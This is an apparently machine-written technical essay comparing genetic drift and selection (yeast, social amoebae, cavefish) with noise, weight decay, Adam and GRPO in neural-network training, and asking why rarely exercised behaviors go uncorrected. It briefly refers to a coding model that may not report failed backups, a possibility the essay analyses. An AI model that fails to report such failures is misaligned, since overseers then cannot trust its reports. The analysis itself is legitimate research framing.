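The robustness was a side effect of drift rather than an adaptation to it. Small populations could not keep designs that needed fine tuning, so the designs that remained were those in which most damaging changes were large enough for selection to remove. A small population may therefore evolve a different design, whereas the idea of a barrier suggests it would evolve a less refined version of the same one. Someone who knew only the best possible design could be wrong about even the general plan of the one that evolved.

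### Traits that organisms rarely use

Comparisons between species vary the strength of drift, while comparisons within an organism hold drift roughly constant and vary how often selection can act. DNA-copying enzymes allow the second kind of comparison. The previous section explained why enzymes that copy little DNA should in theory be inaccurate, and Lynch and colleagues find this pattern in several places. The enzymes that copy past damage make many errors, and those that fill small gaps during ordinary copying make more errors than the main copying enzymes. Proofreading and later repair, which deal only with mistakes left by earlier steps, also have much higher error rates than the first step.

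A popular alternative is that selection favored high error rates in some of these enzymes because extra mutations help a population adapt under stress. This theory doesn't easily explain the gap-filling enzymes, which work during every normal cell division. The enzymes that copy past damage may be inaccurate partly because damaged DNA is hard to read. Weak selection would also leave them inaccurate, so we can't distinguish the two causes from error rates alone.

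Two species of yeast provide a neater comparison. Yeast cells can live with either one or two sets of chromosomes. Budding yeast usually has two, and its mutation rate is lower in that state than in cells with one set and the same genetic background. Fission yeast usually has one, and its single-set cells have the lower rate. Lafond and colleagues present this as a confirmed prediction of the drift-barrier hypothesis, since selection should be strongest on the copying and repair that a species uses most. If having two sets lowered the mutation rate for purely mechanical reasons, it should have done so in both species. But with only two species, there is a one in four chance that the lower rate would occur in the usual state of both by luck.

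Genes that only some individuals use allow a more exact prediction. Suppose every member of a population carries a gene but only a fraction φ switches it on. If a mutation changes fitness by *s* when the gene is on and has no effect otherwise, its average effect is φ·*s*. The result is nearly the same if everyone uses the gene in one generation out of ten. The mutation then multiplies the relative number of its carriers by 1 + *s* once every ten generations, which is equivalent to an advantage of about *s*/10 per generation.

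The measure of selection relative to drift then becomes

S = 4·Ne·φ·s.

Only the product of *Ne* and φ matters, so using a gene a tenth as often weakens selection as much as dividing *Ne* by ten. If S is 4 for a gene in constant use, it is 0.4 when a tenth of individuals use the gene. This raises the fixation rate of slightly harmful mutations from 7 to 81 percent of the neutral rate, by the figures in the previous section.

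Harmful variants in conditionally used genes should also be more common within a species. In a large population, mutation and selection hold a harmful variant at a frequency of about u/s. With conditional use this becomes u/(φ·s), which is ten times higher when φ is 0.1. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression* credits Van Dyken and Wade with a general model of this kind and applies the reasoning to social insects, in which workers and queens use different genes. It also raises the possibility that weak selection explains the rare use, because a gene already under weak selection may drift out of use in one type of individual.

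The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is convenient for testing the prediction. Its cells usually live alone and eat bacteria, but when food runs out they gather into a body that lifts spores off the ground, and some cells die to form its stalk. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* compared the genomes of 67 strains and found that social genes varied more between strains and evolved faster. The details pointed to weaker selection against harmful mutations, with no need for an evolutionary arms race among these genes. Biologists had reason to expect an arms race because a lineage gains by letting others supply the stalk.

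Genes with no social role that were inactive at every stage measured showed the same raised variation. The amoeba presumably uses these genes in some other circumstances. Rare use therefore explains the pattern better than social life does.

The effect should be clearest in small details of a gene. Several three-letter DNA codes can specify the same amino acid, and organisms often use some of these codes more than others, but using a less favored one usually does little harm. In the same amoeba, *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* found weaker preferences in genes active only during the social stage, as the theory predicts. In horned beetles, *Insights into the Development and Evolution of Exaggerated Traits* found that genes more active in one sex or body form had a higher ratio of protein-altering to silent changes. Weaker selection can raise this ratio,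 but so can selection for new proteins. The researchers found signs of selection for new proteins in a few genes but attributed the broader pattern to relaxed selection.

Biologists disagree about how much genome data can reveal about drift. In 2018, Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that the neutral theory had failed as a general account of variation, because selection at some positions affects neighboring ones across much of the genome. Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied the next year that the theory had always included selection against harmful mutations, and that such selection, together with changes in population size, could produce many of the same patterns. This dispute does little to weaken the amoeba results, which compare sets of genes in the same strains. Those genes share one population history, so a past population crash could not easily explain why the rarely used ones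 vary more. Even if Kern and Hahn are right, selection at neighboring positions would make the fate of a mutation with too small an effect to matter by itself more random.

### Cavefish and the loss of eyes

Cave animals are the extreme case, because an animal in permanent darkness never uses its eyes to see. Selection for good eyesight stops, damaging mutations accumulate, and eventually the eyes disappear. Darwin attributed blindness in cave animals to disuse, and later biologists restated his idea in terms of mutation and drift. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* estimates that the same loss has occurred in hundreds and probably thousands of cave lineages. But eyes may also be a burden in a cave, because growing and running them takes energy and food is scarce.

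Geneticists can compare the two explanations in the Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* because its blind cave form can still breed with its sighted surface form. According to *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus*, Protas and colleagues (2007) crossed the two forms and examined more than 500 grandchildren. Each grandchild had a different mixture of cave and surface DNA, so the team could locate regions of the genome that affected the eyes or the number of pigment cells, and determine the effect of each region's cave version. The cave version of every region that affected eye size made the eye smaller. Some cave versions of the pigment regions reduced the number of pigment cells, and others increased it.

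If selection favors smaller eyes, it favors variants that shrink them at every position, so the effects should all point the same way. Biologists have identified 12 genetic regions that affect the eyes, and all 12 point toward smaller eyes. Under drift, each region would be equally likely to enlarge or shrink the eyes, so this would happen only once in 4,096 cases. The effects on pigment point in mixed directions, which looks much more like drift.

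The calculation depends on an assumption that mutation bias could easily violate. Random mutations probably shrink the eye far more often than they enlarge it. If 90 percent of the relevant mutations shrink it, drift alone would produce 12 out of 12 in 28 percent of cases. The pigment results are also less clear than they seem. The paper that describes the cross also links blindness itself to unusually dark skin in the hybrids, so a cave variant might be associated with more pigment only because it damages the eye. Consistent direction is evidence of selection, but how strong that evidence is depends on what mutation would do without selection.

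Migration gives a separate reason to think selection caused the blindness. Surface fish still wander into the caves, making up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of the cave population each generation, and they bring working versions of the eye genes. Without them, the perhaps five million generations these fish have lived in caves could have been long enough for eyes to decay by chance. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* calculates that for the cave variants to predominate, selection for them would have to be about 48 times stronger than migration, which requires an *s* of at least 0.005, and up to 0.5 at the highest migration rates. Even an *s* of 0.005 exceeds 1/*Ne* in the caves, where *Ne* is only 400 to 1,400. Laboratory experiments have found no difference in fitness, although they could easily miss an advantage of half a percent.

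Selection might also have removed the eyes without acting on them directly. Unlike surface fish, cavefish swim toward vibrations in the water, which probably helps them find food in the dark. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* proposed that selection for this behavior and its sense organs reduced the eyes as a side effect. Two regions of the genome affected both the behavior and eye size. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, objected that this does not show that any one gene affects both, because each region contains many genes and separate neighboring genes could affect the behavior and the eyes. He thought that direct selection, side effects and drift had probably all contributed.

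A later genome study, *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, found signs of selection in genes associated with the loss of eyes, pigment and sleep in several cave populations. It also argues that drift is unlikely to have produced the same losses repeatedly in distantly related animals. This argument is weaker than the genetic evidence, because where mutation mostly damages a trait, repeated loss is expected once selection stops maintaining it.

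Selection probably contributed to the loss of the eyes, but its role in the loss of pigment is less certain. Disuse alone doesn't show that either trait was unselected. It removes the benefit of a trait, but the trait may still have disadvantages or share genes with something the animal uses every day.

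## Gradient signal and noise for behaviors that training seldom exercises

A behavior that training seldom exercises is much like the eyes of a cavefish. The objective rarely acts on it directly, but any update to the model's shared parameters can alter it. Gradient descent and natural selection share a rule that determines how much such a trait changes and in which direction.

### Price's equation and its gradient form

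The geneticist George Price found a way to split the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts:

change in average x = Cov(w, x) + E(w·Δx).

Here x is an individual's value of the trait, w is its number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δx is its offspring's average value minus its own. The covariance Cov(w, x) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, so it measures the effect of selection. E(w·Δx) is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, which could come from mutation.

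Suppose half the members of a population are 10 cm long and the other half are 12 cm long, with relative fitnesses of 0.95 and 1.05. The covariance between length and relative fitness is 0.05 cm, so selection raises the average length from 11 to 11.05 cm. If offspring are on average 0.02 cm shorter than their parents, the average rises by only 0.03 cm.

Frank (2025) emphasizes in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the equation is true by definition. It becomes more informative when we write the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. Selection therefore stops if either the variance or the slope is zero. In the example, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.05.

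Gradient descent follows a similar rule. Let x be some behavior of a model, such as the probability that the coding model from the first section reports the failed backups. The gradient ∇x lists how fast x would rise with an increase in each parameter. A training step changes the parameters by −η∇L, so for small steps the behavior changes by

Δx = −η·(∇x · ∇L).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the parameter changes that lower the loss also tend to increase x, the behavior becomes more common, even if nobody intended it. If the loss doesn't depend on any parameter that affects x, x doesn't change.

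This is the gradient form of Price's equation. When a trait and fitness both depend on many genes, geneticists can calculate their covariance by multiplying the trait's slope on each gene by fitness's slope on each gene, weighting the products by how the genes vary, and adding them up. Gradient descent computes the same kind of sum, with the negative of the loss as fitness and the step size η in place of genetic variation.

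The rule also shows why rare behaviors receive little direct correction. Suppose that a fraction f of the training examples exercise the behavior. We can call f the behavior's exposure. If the average loss is L₁ on those examples and L₂ on all the others, the total loss is f·L₁ + (1 − f)·L₂, and the behavior changes by

Δx = −η·f·(∇x · ∇L₁) − η·(1 − f)·(∇x · ∇L₂).

Exposure multiplies the direct signal, just as the share of individuals that use a gene multiplies selection on it. The rest of the expression is interference, the change in one behavior caused by training on others. At an exposure of one in a million, interference has the larger effect unless its dot product is about a million times smaller than the direct signal's. Exposure to failed backups was zero during reinforcement learning, so any change in the model's disposition at that stage came from interference.

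The direct signal also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the behavior. If the loss on the relevant examples depends only on x, the direct signal is −η·f·ℓ′(x)·|∇x|², where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the loss on the behavior and |∇x|² is the behavior's sensitivity to the parameters. This sensitivity is analogous to heritable variation in a population. A behavior that matters a great deal to the objective can still improve slowly if it is rare or if the parameters hardly affect it.

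### An illustrative barrier

Chance can outweigh a weak signal only if training is noisy, and it often is. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic froze a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and compared the updates that different batches would have produced. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches.) With 1,024 images per batch, the updates pointed in nearly the same direction. With four images, the most common angle between two updates was about 80 degrees, so they had little in common.

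A simple model illustrates what such noise could do to a rare behavior. The model uses a published formula but is not itself a published result. Let θ be the error in a single parameter, measured from the value that would be best for the behavior. On an example that exercises the behavior, this error raises the loss by hθ²/2, where h is the curvature. Only a fraction f of examples exercise the behavior, so the average gradient is f·h·θ.

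The noise comes from two sources. The behavior's own examples disagree with one another, with variance σ², and they contribute in proportion to f. The other examples push the parameter about through interference, with variance τ². Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B, a relation that *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) builds on. The noise in one step therefore has variance (f·σ² + τ²)/B, and the error changes as follows:

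θ ← (1 − η·f·h)·θ + η·noise.

Each step removes a small fraction of the error and adds a random amount. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the exact long-run variance of a process of this form. For small steps, it is approximately

η·(σ² + τ²/f) / (2·h·B).

The starting error falls to 37 percent of its original size after about 1/(η·f·h) steps, which we can call the settling time.

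The σ² part sets a floor on the error that doesn't depend on the exposure f, because a rarer behavior's own examples contribute less signal and less noise in the same proportion. The interference part grows as 1/f, because the common examples keep pushing the parameter however rarely the behavior's own examples correct it.

In the following table, h, σ² and τ² are 1, the step size η is 0.01 and the batch size B is 100. The noise columns give standard deviations.

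| Exposure (f) | Settling time in steps | Long-run noise | Starting error left after 100,000 steps | Noise after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.023 | practically none | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.071 | practically none | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.22 | 37% | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 0.71 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 7.1 | 99.9% | 0.32 |

At an exposure of one in a million, the long-run noise would be enormous, but a run of 100,000 steps is far too short to reach that level. The model sees only about ten examples of the behavior, which reduce the starting error by 0.1 percent, while interference adds noise of about 0.3. If the parameter started 5 units from its best value, replicate runs would all end about 5 units away, and the starting value would predict the outcome well. If it started 0.1 units away, chance would matter more than the starting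 value. The parameter resembles a nearly neutral position in a genome, where the ancestral state is usually the best prediction over short periods.

Without interference, a rare behavior hardly moves. Setting τ² to zero in the last row reduces the noise after 100,000 steps from 0.32 to 0.0003. Low exposure alone therefore doesn't make a disposition random.

The model also has a counterpart to the threshold of about 1/*Ne* that determines whether a mutation is nearly neutral. In the long run, the remaining error in a rare behavior raises the average training loss by about η·τ²/(4·B), which is 0.000025 with the values in the table. This amount doesn't depend on the exposure or the curvature. If perfecting a behavior would lower the average loss by much less than that, training cannot keep the behavior close to perfect. In this respect, B/η acts like effective population size, since larger batches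 and smaller steps let training preserve smaller improvements. But smaller steps also slow the learning of rare behaviors, so after a fixed number of steps, more of the starting error remains.

Others have compared noise in training to temperature. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, mention earlier work that defined the temperature of training as proportional to η/B. They trained a small and a large network on the same images at fixed step sizes. The small network could not fit every image, and its loss leveled off higher at larger step sizes. The large network could fit them all, and its loss kept falling toward zero at small step sizes.

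The difference arises because a model that fits every example perfectly has no errors left to correct, so the gradient noise disappears along with the loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that large foundation models generally cannot memorize their training data. Noise from common examples should therefore persist throughout their pretraining. If a developer later fine-tunes a large model by training it further on a small dataset, the model may come to fit every example. Interference would then stop, and rare behaviors would stay as they were at that point.

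### Whether interference drags or randomizes

The weakest assumption in the illustrative model is that common examples push the parameter at random without favoring any value. Studies of gradient noise suggest that they often do favor one. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that batch noise near a minimum of the loss is roughly proportional to the curvature in each direction. Parameters that examples push hard in both directions are therefore also parameters on which the loss depends strongly. With small steps, the stronger pull toward the minimum cancels the stronger noise, and the parameters fluctuate about equally in every direction. The same cancellation gave the behavior's own examples a fixed noise floor. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) measured the relation between noise and curvature in a network and found that it held approximately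 even far from a minimum, and especially well in directions of low curvature.

If interference follows this pattern, the common examples have a curvature of their own, *g*, and a preferred value for the parameter, at a distance *m* from the value that is best for the rare behavior. The parameter then settles on average at an error of

g·m / (f·h + g).

With *g* and *h* equal to 1 and an exposure of one in a million, the error is almost exactly *m*. The noise around that value is only 0.007, compared with 7.1 in the table, because the common examples constrain the parameter. Such a disposition would not be effectively unselected, since a developer who repeated the training many times would see the same behavior every time, the one that suits common situations.

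A behavior that training seldom exercises may therefore stay where it started, or common examples may shift it predictably. It drifts randomly only if it depends on some combination of parameters that common examples disturb with noise but don't push toward any particular value. A large network might contain many such combinations, because it can usually produce the same outputs in more than one way.

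Research on representational drift shows that noise can move a network among equally good solutions. Neuroscientists use the term for a gradual change in how neurons respond to the same stimulus while an animal's performance stays the same. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo found the same effect in artificial networks that kept training after learning their task. Some of these networks had to represent the directions in which their inputs varied most and ignore the rest. Variation in the ignored directions kept pushing the weights slightly away from a solution. Learning then restored performance by moving the weights to a slightly different solution, and over time the internal representation rotated.

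For inputs with a simple structure, Pashakhanloo derived the rate of this movement in a one-layer network as approximately

η³·λ²·(m − 1)·(n − m) / 8,

where *n* is now the number of inputs, *m* the number of outputs, and λ the variance of the ignored inputs relative to that of the relevant ones. Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes the movement four times as fast, and doubling the step size makes it eight times as fast. Simulations matched the formula closely. With images of handwritten digits, the movement stopped altogether when the network had enough outputs to represent everything, since nothing was then left to ignore.

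The effect can be very slow. With a step size of 0.01, five inputs, three outputs and a λ of 0.1, the formula implies that a large rotation takes on the order of 100 million steps. The illustrative model predicts faster movement because its noise variance grows with η² rather than η³. In Pashakhanloo's networks, the noise has no component along the set of solutions when the weights are exactly at a solution. The noise moves the weights along the set only because they are usually slightly off it.

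The internal representation changes here, while the behavior that training exercises stays the same. In another experiment, a network learned to report a position on a ring while ignoring irrelevant inputs. Its internal neurons gradually came to respond to different positions, but its reports remained accurate, and positions with similar representations continued to have similar ones. A behavior that depended only on these similarities would not change, but one that depended on particular neurons might if training never exercised it, because training would then not correct it for the rotation. Pashakhanloo did not test this, and the mathematical results apply to linear networks with small step sizes.

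### Published links between evolution and training

Frank's paper goes beyond Price's equation and argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms change in the same general way:

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

The force is the slope of performance on the parameters or traits. The metric determines how far the system moves in response to that slope. In a population, the metric is the pattern of variation and covariation among traits, while in simple gradient descent it is the step size. Bias covers systematic changes that the current slope doesn't cause, such as momentum from earlier steps. Frank notes that noise dominates where the slope is comparatively weak, and that larger batches reduce the noise. Selection and genetic drift have the same qualitative relationship.

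Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, so it can describe both selection and training without implying that they behave alike. Frank adds the noise term, which matters most for nearly neutral traits, separately instead of deriving it from Price's equation. Genetic drift follows a specific formula and stops once a variant is lost or reaches fixation. Gradient noise has no such general form, so Grimmer's proof that gradient descent can simulate asexual evolution requires specially designed noise.

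Selection and training also differ in how long they can keep responding. Strong selection uses up variation, so a population's response weakens until mutation supplies more. In training, a developer can hold the step size constant indefinitely. If a neural network's behavior is poorly refined, the cause therefore need not be that training ran out of variation.

A more specific link concerns population size. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, modeled populations in which each individual encounters its own randomly chosen environment in every generation, much as each training step uses its own batch. When selection is strong and mutation is weak, this reduces the effective population size to approximately

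N / (1 + V/w²),

where *w* is now average fitness and V is the variance of fitness across environments. If the standard deviation of fitness is half its average, the effective size falls by 20 percent. If the two are equal, it falls by half. In simulations with 128 individuals, sampling environments in this way favored genotypes that did reasonably well everywhere over specialists with higher average fitness.

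This result is about evolution, though it borrows an idea from machine learning. It shows that sampling different conditions can weaken selection in a finite population, but a network in training has no population size N to reduce. The result therefore supports the illustrative model's comparison between *Ne* and B/η only indirectly. The formula also assumes strong selection, whereas the traits considered here are under weak selection.

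Kucharavy and colleagues connect the two fields more directly. They studied algorithms that try random changes to a network's parameters and keep the one that lowers the loss most. As the number of attempts increases and the changes become smaller, the chosen change converges on the gradient step. But a close match requires an impractical number of attempts. With more than 100 parameters, a random change almost never comes within 30 degrees of the gradient. The algorithm works anyway, because many other directions also lower the loss. With 20 attempts per step, it trained a network of about 10,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits with more than 60 percent accuracy in 800 steps.

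The theory assumes that population size multiplied by the selection coefficient is far above one, so it leaves out the nearly neutral case. It supports the comparison between evolution and training for behaviors that the objective strongly favors or disfavors, where agential prediction was already most plausible. It provides little evidence about dispositions that barely affect the loss.

Noise is also structured differently in training than in evolution. Mutations at separate genes mostly arise independently, but a batch affects many parameters at once. If every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, batch noise moves them together. The average noise level across a network can therefore be a poor guide to the noise in one behavior.

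### What takes the place of mutation bias

In biology, a trait stops improving at the drift barrier partly because random changes to a well-tuned trait usually damage it. Kucharavy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they randomly changed a network's parameters. About half of the changes improved performance before training, but all of them were harmful by the end. Gradient descent, however, doesn't select among random changes. Its noise averages to zero and pushes a parameter toward its best value as often as away from it. If rare behaviors deteriorate in a consistent direction, the cause must be something other than this noise, such as interference or a systematic feature of the training algorithm.

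Weight decay is one such feature. It shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, and developers use it to make training more stable. Frank classifies it as a bias and observes that parameters which improve performance only weakly end up near zero. In the illustrative model, suppose the best value of a parameter for the rare behavior is *v* and the strength of weight decay is λ, which now has nothing to do with the variance of inputs. The parameter's long-run average is

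f·h·v / (f·h + λ).

With *h* equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.001, the average is 99 percent of the best value at an exposure of 0.1, 50 percent at 0.001, and 0.1 percent at one in a million. This is the same kind of compromise that Lynch and Menor found between selection and mutation bias. A parameter that no example affects also shrinks, losing 63 percent of its value in 100,000 steps at a step size of 0.01.

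Experiments show that weight decay most harms a language model's performance on the tokens it sees least often. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on movie reviews, using several strengths of weight decay. They compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss that counts each distinct token equally, however rare.

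| Weight decay | Ordinary loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At the strongest weight decay, the balanced loss was about two and a half times its value without weight decay, while the ordinary loss had risen by a third. A developer who monitored only the ordinary loss could easily miss most of the damage. The models also learned rare tokens more slowly than common ones, and stronger weight decay widened the gap. These models fitted a small dataset almost perfectly, so the size of the effect may differ in large-scale pretraining.

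Most developers train language models with Adam or a related optimizer instead of simple gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a parameter with small or infrequent gradients takes larger steps than it otherwise would. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that under simple gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam was much less sensitive to this problem, which helps explain why it works so well for language.

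Adam can thus partly offset low exposure. Suppose a parameter matters only to one behavior, which appears in a small fraction f of batches. The parameter's average gradient is proportional to f, but Adam divides it by the gradient's typical size, which is proportional to the square root of f if Adam's running average covers many appearances. A hundredfold drop in exposure then weakens the signal only tenfold. This advantage disappears if common examples also contribute to the parameter's gradient, because they then determine its typical size and the signal is again proportional to f. Adam divides the noise by the same number as the signal, so it speeds up learning without making the gradient more informative.

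Adam can systematically underestimate the probability of a token when the gaps between its appearances are longer than the span of Adam's running averages (Kar, 2026, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*). Training pushes a rare token's probability up sharply when the token appears and down slightly on all other steps. Under simple gradient descent, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's actual frequency. Adam scales each push down by its estimate of the typical gradient size. That estimate is highest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push, and it fades while the token is absent, which makes the downward pushes larger.

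Kar solved the problem for RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum, with a token that appears at regular intervals. If κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory, the predicted probability settles at a fraction

κ / (2·(e^(κ/2) − 1))

of the correct value. With a memory of 20 steps, which is a common setting, a token that appears once in 20 steps gets 77 percent of its correct probability. A token that appears once in 100 steps gets 22 percent, and one that appears once in 200 steps gets 3 percent. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

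Irregular appearances made the error larger for rare tokens. A small language model trained using Adam with a memory of 20 steps typically gave the rarest tokens about 7 percent of their correct probability. With a memory of 1,000 steps, the figure was about 94 percent. With simple gradient descent, it was about 80 percent, a shortfall Kar attributes to incomplete training.

Two runs with the same optimizer would share this error, so it is not random. It does not come from the objective either, so a prediction based only on minimizing the loss would give the wrong probability every time. The error is probably small in most pretraining, where batches contain millions of tokens and only extremely rare tokens are absent for long. Kar expects it to affect many more tokens when developers fine-tune models with small batches, though nobody has measured it in a large language model.

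Noise can also move weights in a particular direction, even though each push averages to zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied why training often leaves some of a network's neurons, its basic computing units, with no function. In most modern networks, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, so those weights stay at zero. Gradient noise also shrinks as the weights approach zero, which can trap them there.

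Suppose noise multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9 at each step, with equal probability. The average over many runs stays the same, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the weight by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, a typical weight has shrunk to less than 1 percent of its starting value, while a few very large ones keep the average up.

Chen and colleagues derived a condition for when this pull toward zero is stronger than the signal. It can be stronger even if the loss would be lower with the neuron in use. Applied to a rare behavior, the condition implies another kind of barrier. Suppose that using a weight of size θ lowers the average loss by f·a·θ²/2, where *a* measures its benefit on the relevant examples, and that common examples produce gradient noise with a standard deviation of c·θ. The weight collapses toward zero if

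f·a < η·c² / (2·B).

With *a* and *c* equal to 1, a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 100, this collapse happens at exposures below 0.00005. Even with no signal, a typical weight would take about two million steps to shrink to 37 percent of its size. With a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 10, it would take only about 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues found neurons that had vanished or become copies of one another in real networks, and they argue that the resulting simplicity helps networks perform well on new data. A neuron used only for a rare behavior could be lost in the same way, although they did not test whether rare behaviors are especially vulnerable.

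## Behaviors that reinforcement learning seldom samples or does not distinguish

In pretraining, the data determine how often a model sees each kind of example. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so what it sees also depends on what it already tends to do. Training can refine how the coding model reads the failing test if it does so in nearly every attempt, but a reward for looking at the backups would have little effect if the model looked at them in only one attempt in a million.

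Reinforcement learning can fail to select for or against a behavior because the model almost never tries it, so training rarely scores it, or because the reward is the same with or without it. For example, a grader that only runs tests gives a clearly written program and a confusing one the same score if both pass. A model mostly keeps its starting tendency when a behavior is rarely tried, but equal rewards can turn a slight starting tendency into a fixed habit.

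### Comparing attempts within a group

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each prompt several times and compares the attempts with one another. The model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) made 16 attempts per prompt. In a slightly simplified form, an attempt with reward *r* gets the score

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

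This score is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts solve the problem and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.45, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The Indic model's developers discarded such groups and sampled new ones.

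Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, a tiny difference in reward has the same effect as a large one when nothing else in the group varies. If one of sixteen attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 3.75. The advantage is the same if that attempt earns 1.01 and the rest earn 1.00. But if half the attempts pass and half fail, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and an extra 0.01 adds only about 0.02 to an attempt's advantage. How strongly GRPO selects for a slightly better behavior thus depends on what else varies between attempts at the same prompt. Biology has no close counterpart, since a mutation's advantage doesn't grow a hundredfold when the rest of the population is uniform.

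The same division can amplify random differences in scores. If a second model grades sixteen equally good attempts, and its scores vary slightly at random, GRPO scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. The random effects partly cancel over many prompts, but a behavior with no real effect on quality can drift in the meantime. A program that counts passed tests doesn't cause this problem, because equally good attempts usually get the same score.

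### Behaviors the model hardly ever tries

If each attempt shows a behavior with probability *p*, a group of 16 contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16.

At a *p* of 0.0001, about 16 groups in 10,000 contain the behavior, and at 0.000001, about 0.16 do. At the lower value, a training run with 100,000 groups would include the behavior 1.6 times on average, and one run in five would never include it. These figures assume that every prompt gives the model an opportunity to show the behavior. If only a fraction of prompts do, the number of groups containing it falls in the same proportion.

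Rarity slows learning twice. Consider a model that chooses between two actions according to a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of the first action. The first action's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If its reward is higher by Δr, the slope of the average reward on θ is Δr·p(1 − p), so a gradient step changes θ by

η·Δr·p(1 − p).

The factor of *p* is there because the model can only learn from the action when it takes it. But a change in θ also has less effect on the probability of a rare action, and this brings in p(1 − p) a second time. The expected change in the probability is approximately

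Δp = η·Δr·p²(1 − p)².

In the standard model of selection, the frequency p of a variant with selective advantage s changes by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. A beneficial variant that becomes a hundred times rarer spreads a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms, but its carriers still outreproduce the others by the same percentage. By contrast, a rewarded action that becomes a hundred times rarer gains probability ten thousand times more slowly.

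The table below shows how long a behavior takes to reach a probability of one half when *s* and η·Δr are both 0.01. The figures leave out chance, which would often eliminate a rare variant or keep a rare action from appearing.

| Starting probability | Groups of 16 that contain it, per 10,000 | Generations under selection | Steps under the two-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,147 | 220 | 1,330 |
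| 0.01 | 1,485 | 460 | 10,800 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 930 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.16 | 1,390 | 100 million |

GRPO doesn't remove this effect for very rare behaviors. When an attempt is the only success in its group, dividing by the standard deviation makes its advantage four times as large, but the model still has to produce a success first. The table is less reliable for large update steps. An update that adds 1 to the logit of a rare behavior makes it 2.7 times as likely, so a few lucky samples early in training could make the behavior's frequency rise rapidly in one run but not in another.

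The slowdown applies to unwanted behaviors too. If the behavior earns less reward than the alternative, with η·Δr now −0.01, its probability falls from 10 percent to 1 percent in about 9,500 steps. The next tenfold reduction takes about 90,000 steps, and the one after that about 900,000, because the rarer the behavior becomes, the fewer examples there are to learn from. Under natural selection of the same strength, every tenfold reduction would take roughly 230 generations.

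This produces something close to a drift barrier, though the main cause is rarity rather than noise. Suppose interference from other training adds a small amount *m* to the behavior's logit at each step. The penalty and the interference balance when *p* is approximately m/(η·|Δr|). With *m* at 0.00001 and the same penalty as before, the model keeps misbehaving in about one attempt in a thousand, however long training lasts. The formula resembles u/s, the frequency at which mutation and selection hold a harmful variant.

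The extreme case is a behavior that the model never produces. In the usual view, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with round numbers, a model that solves 10 percent of math problems might reach 80 percent through reinforcement learning, but one that solves none will make no progress because every reward is zero.

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) fits this view. The researchers taught a small language model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. One version of the model learned to work forward through the operations, another learned to work backward from the end, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three solved about 80 percent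 of short problems. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version leveled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only version at about 50 percent, and neither discovered the method it lacked. The version with both methods quickly exceeded 95 percent, mostly by learning which method suits which problem.

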